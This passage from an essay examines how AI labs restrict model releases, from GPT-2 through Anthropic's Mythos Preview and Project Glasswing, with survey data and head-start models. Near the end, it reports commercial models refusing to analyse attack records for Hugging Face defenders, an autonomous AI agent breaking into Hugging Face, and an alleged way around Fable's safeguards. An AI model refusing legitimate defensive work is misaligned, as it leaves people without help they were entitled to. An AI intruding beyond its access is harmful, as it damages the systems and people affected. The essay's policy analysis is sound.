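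He softened his strict position in places. He accepted that because most machine learning has many uses, a research ban could cover only narrow applications, and that even a narrow ban would limit scientific freedom. In his conclusion he called for limits on how researchers share their findings, but not on legitimate research questions. He also saw promise in hosted services that give authorised people access to a model, though he admitted that they could concentrate power in a few organisations. These views put him at the cautious end of the options that Ovadya and Whittlestone describe.

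### Whether the dispute is about facts or values

Ovadya and Whittlestone had tried in July 2019 to explain why people disagreed about release. They identified four sources of disagreement:

- Values: some people treat openness as a principle and oppose any restriction.
- Beliefs about risks: some worry most about misuse, and others about a few labs gaining too much power or the public panicking over exaggerated dangers.
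- Beliefs about efficacy: some think restrictions are futile because the technology will spread anyway, while others think a delay gives time to build defences.
- Beliefs about future needs: people who expect much more powerful systems soon have reason to develop careful habits now, even if current models are fairly harmless.

Whittlestone and Ovadya revised this account in October 2019 in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. The paper begins with a conflict in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of ethical principles for AI. The declaration's prudence principle supports restricting access when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety. Under its democratic participation principle, AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". The conflict is limited, since the prudence principle covers only probable and serious harm and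 could be read as an exception to the general rule of openness.

The main change was in how Whittlestone and Ovadya treated values. They still accepted that some people value openness for its own sake, but now suggested that the weight a person gives to openness or prudence usually depends on the other three kinds of belief. They hoped that discussing these beliefs would make the debate less polarised.

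Ovadya and Whittlestone also replaced July's six components with five questions: what the options for release are, when researchers should use each one, what process should govern the choice, who should take part, and who should manage and fund the system. They argued that clear procedures could stop labs from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. They also called for more research into the harms of reduced openness, which their July recommendations had not done.

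Whittlestone and Ovadya presented their claim about beliefs as a hypothesis and did not test it. The hypothesis fits much of the dispute over GPT-2 and Grover. Zellers and OpenAI disagreed about how useful the models were to attackers, how much difference withholding them would make, and what defenders needed. Better evidence could in principle settle all three questions.

Other cases fit less well. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his team published its own model, CTRL, he still argued for openness, but now on the grounds that such models were dangerous. He may have come to believe that openness helps defenders, which would be a factual belief, or he may have preferred openness all along. Hagendorff cites a clearer example. When asked whether they would publish a method that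 could break encryption, mathematicians typically said they would post it online at once, because they had a right to publish their work.

A similar division remained in 2026. Smith and colleagues held a workshop on the future of open AI, for which 75 people registered. Participants shared broad hopes such as social justice and democratic control, but their proposals conflicted over whether openness was a goal in itself or a means to other goals, and whether it should be compulsory. The organisers inferred these conflicts mainly from contradictory proposals, so the workshop cannot show how many people held each view.

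It is also still unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Until that is known, people have to make a value judgment about whether researchers who lose access or victims of misuse should bear the consequences of a mistake. Whittlestone and Ovadya were probably right that much of the argument concerns facts, but agreement on those facts would not end it.

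### What researchers thought in 2019

A survey from the same period gives a better idea of how common these opinions were. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

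About 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review of work that might cause harm, including 20% who strongly agreed. The survey defined such review as a norm or policy of serious, informed discussion about the ethics of publishing, so respondents could agree without wanting to withhold anything.

Support for mandatory sharing depended on what was being shared. Of those asked about each item, 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most of the others did not want models kept secret. On average, respondents thought the field should encourage researchers to share models but not require them to. Answers from people at universities and companies did not differ significantly.

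Survey respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and tended to have less-cited work, and the survey probably missed many people who build commercial products. Zhang and colleagues did not ask why respondents held their views on sharing, so the results cannot show whether they disagreed about facts or values.

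## Whether restricting release has worked since 2019

Ovadya and Whittlestone hoped that labs could slow the spread of risky work, that the field would build institutions to decide when to slow it, and that defenders would use the extra time. Labs have since made enough release decisions to test all three hopes, although the most revealing recent case involves hacking rather than fake voices or video.

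### Published weights and hosted models

Few labs copied the staged release of GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry instead tested models, added safeguards and then released them. OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a hosted service, while Meta published the weights of its Llama models.

Commey (2026) compared the timing of five releases in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. OpenAI published GPT-2's largest weights 264 days after announcing the model. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had their weights published on the day they were announced. The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. Commey picked these cases to illustrate different paths, so they do not show how common each path is.

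The access ratchet clearly applies to published weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that anyone can copy them indefinitely, and that further training can remove a model's safeguards at little cost. Licences are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

These are language models, but voice and image generators are also files of weights, so the same should hold for them.

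A small group could download a model's weights and still lack the hardware to run them. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, deployment of such a model remains hard even after publication. Smaller versions are easier to deploy, and DeepSeek published six of them alongside R1.

A company can withdraw a hosted model. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for every customer after an order from the US government, then restored access over the following weeks. But a company cannot stop rivals from catching up. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Some of this evidence comes from only a handful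 of simulated networks, so the estimate is rough. If it holds, a lab that keeps a model private can expect someone to publish a similar one within about half a year.

### Ethics statements and peer review

Conferences were among the first institutions to respond to the debate. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to write a statement about the broader impact of their work. In 2021 it introduced a checklist covering societal impact, reproducibility, transparency and research ethics.

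The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) proposed more measures in six recommendations. It said researchers should disclose more about their work, including its purpose and the computing it used, and make it normal to discuss consequences. Research leaders should review risks earlier in a project and commend people who identify them. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in ordinary peer review and set up a separate review process for risk. For video manipulation, the Partnership suggested that authors describe legitimate uses, such as film effects, alongside harmful ones, such as non-consensual deepfakes, and point to countermeasures such as detectors.

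The Partnership postponed several of the harder tasks, including access to experts, advisory bodies and a way to sort research by risk. Ovadya and Whittlestone had asked for outside experts and a rubric two years earlier. The Partnership also acknowledged that some AI research bypasses peer review, which limits what any conference rule can achieve.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), a later audit, suggests that researchers often acknowledge a risk without trying to reduce it. It examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 in which researchers built AI agents to carry out cyberattacks in tests. Thirty-one papers mentioned possible misuse, but only eight reported a concrete countermeasure, such as limiting access or giving defenders specific advice about AI attackers. Forty-nine described precautions to protect the experiment itself.

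Half of the papers that Happe and Cito reviewed came without public code or attack prompts. The authors said they were limiting access for security reasons in only four of these 27 papers, and did not mention availability in the other 23. Withholding was the only concrete countermeasure that Happe and Cito found in this half. Authors who released code or prompts were more likely to acknowledge misuse (70%, compared with 44% of those who did not), so many of the others may not have thought about release. Happe and Cito could record only what authors reported, and some may have taken precautions they did not mention.

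Security conferences have since become stricter. Under their 2026 rules, six can reject papers that do not meet their ethics requirements. USENIX Security requires authors to list their mitigations or the risks they have not mitigated. Happe and Cito doubt that these rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by documenting harm without preventing it. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for releasing model weights, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

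### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

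Anthropic explained in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that many companies would soon have one. It therefore wanted defenders to find the flaws first. In June, Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was probably 6 to 12 months ahead of its rivals.

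Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director during the release of GPT-2, was by now a co-founder of Anthropic. The evidence of danger was much stronger this time. OpenAI had listed ways people might misuse GPT-2, whereas Anthropic could point to real software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits and its predecessor only two.

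The two decisions also differ on the three dimensions that Ovadya and Whittlestone described:

| Dimension | GPT-2 in 2019 | Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Weights of the smaller versions, then of the full model | Hosted access without weights |
| Timing | Larger versions in stages over nine months | No fixed date; public release to wait for better safeguards |
| Distribution | The public, plus four research partners for unreleased versions | About 50 selected organisations |

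OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2, while Anthropic's partners on Mythos could repair their own software. If Shevlane and Dafoe are right that software is easier to fix than public trust, the case for delaying release was much stronger for Mythos than for GPT-2.

Some analysts still dismissed the restriction as marketing, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026). The security firm AISLE raised a more substantial objection, having found that openly available models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. However, AISLE had given these models the pieces of code that contained the flaws. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that finding weak points among millions of lines of code is hard, and that automating this step was significant. AISLE's result shows that skilled attackers already had part of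 the capability, but it does not show that withholding Mythos was pointless.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* accepted that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly, but objected that outsiders could not check its decision. Anthropic had not published how often Mythos raised false alarms. The essay warned that 50 companies could not replace specialists in medical devices, industrial controls or regional banking software. It called for wider access for researchers.

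Anthropic reported in May that outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but the reviewers rated only 62% as high or critical.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. It said it had yet to develop the safeguards needed for a public release. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. In *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, Poireault (2026) described Fable 5 as the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. When a user raises certain sensitive topics, a weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved users.

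Exclusive access had lasted nine weeks. Anthropic said that it and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly, though it expected that someone would eventually find one. This testing had taken several weeks, so it is unclear what changed between the two announcements.

Anthropic later widened access to Mythos. In October it merged Glasswing and a separate verification programme into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. By 30 November it was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to verified security teams in the US public sector, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

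### What defenders fixed

Defenders could find flaws much faster than they could fix them. By 22 May, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic noted that many of its reports were recent and that its count probably missed some fixes.

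Human review was another bottleneck. By 8 October Anthropic's models had flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service scans projects whose maintainers sign up. The security company VulnCheck thinks the service shifts the checking onto those maintainers, and reported that curl, one of the projects, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

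VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Many findings were still waiting for review, so these figures do not mean that maintainers ignored more than 99% of the reports. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also pointed out that the record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix privately in their own products.

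Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, or about 12%. The two sets of figures may reflect different ways of counting fixes, but most of the known open-source flaws still had no confirmed fix long after Fable 5 became public.

Companies that control their own code did better, even without Mythos. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, an already public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said they were this fast largely because they were repairing their own code. This suggests that staff who can write and approve a patch matter at least as much as the strongest model. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, which addresses the shortage of such staff more directly than wider access to Mythos would.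 None of these figures measures how many attacks the delay prevented.

### When a head start pays

Two mathematical models from 2026 help explain what a delay can achieve. The first, from *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), treats each software flaw as a race between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from a published patch. Each turn lasts a week, and a better AI model raises the chance of completing a step that week.

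Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker with Mythos has a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and, once it is found, a 26% chance each week of writing an exploit. The average wait for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success, so the two steps take about seven weeks. A defender with Mythos has weekly chances of 31% for finding the flaw, 31% for patching it and 37% for testing the patch. With another week to ship the patch, the defender takes about ten weeks, so the attacker usually wins.

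If the attacker has only the previous model, Opus 4.6, the chances fall to 22% and 14%. The attack then takes nearly 12 weeks, so the defender usually ships first. Full installation takes another nine weeks, so the head start reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. Withholding Mythos from everyone would not create this head start, because both sides would be using the older model.

When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates, early access for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on which model the lab was releasing. For Mythos, the best head start was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. Anthropic gave defenders nine weeks, which was shorter than either, although Fable's safeguards kept attackers from gaining all of Mythos's abilities at that point.

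The argument depends on attackers staying a generation behind, which Landolt and colleagues assume. Their success rates are estimates that GPT-5.1 made from benchmark results while playing five security experts. The ideal length of the delay also depends on a penalty for delaying that they chose themselves.

Commey's model allows attackers to get a similar system elsewhere, for example by stealing it or using a rival's release. A head start then works only if defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders deploy at an average rate of *d* per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of *a* per year, and the head start lasts *T* years. The probability that defenders finish first is:

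*P = d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)T))*

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year head start would succeed 11% of the time, and a longer one would barely help. In Commey's main example, defenders need about five months and attackers just over a year. A one-year head start would then succeed about 70% of the time, but a nine-week one about a third of the time.

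Restricting release can also give attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than the defenders whom a lab has excluded. Safeguards hindered defenders in a similar way in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models as the main cause of the intrusion, so keeping that model unreleased had not contained it. One incident cannot show how often either problem occurs.

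Across Commey's 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing weights with safeguards was best in 44%, a head start for defenders in 31%, continued restriction in 18% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. Commey does not conclude from this that labs should publish everything. The percentages reflect the range of assumptions Commey chose, not the probability that each policy is right. With a wider range, continued restriction was best in 32%. Nobody has measured how long capable attackers take to find a substitute, or how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, though the Glasswing figures suggest that defenders are slow to do this for open-source software.

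### Who decides

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that the public was relying on the judgment of a few private actors who were not accountable to it. OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-5.4-Cyber to the general public, and CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) gives GPT-Rosalind as another example of restricted access.

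On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the order did not explain the security concern in detail, but that the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration that exposed a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the dispute, but its request for a clear process is reasonable whoever was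 right about the risk.

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government relaxed the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had worked with Anthropic during the intervening two weeks. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted that the United States still had no set process for approving such models. Ovadya and Whittlestone had hoped for agreed procedures and independent advice, but in these cases a company and then a government improvised their decisions.

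On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, but withheld the methods. The announcement alerted defenders, but it also revealed to attackers that there was something to find, which is the attention hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone described. The agreement makes either rival less likely to publish to get ahead, but it does not bind anyone else who discovers the same weaknesses.
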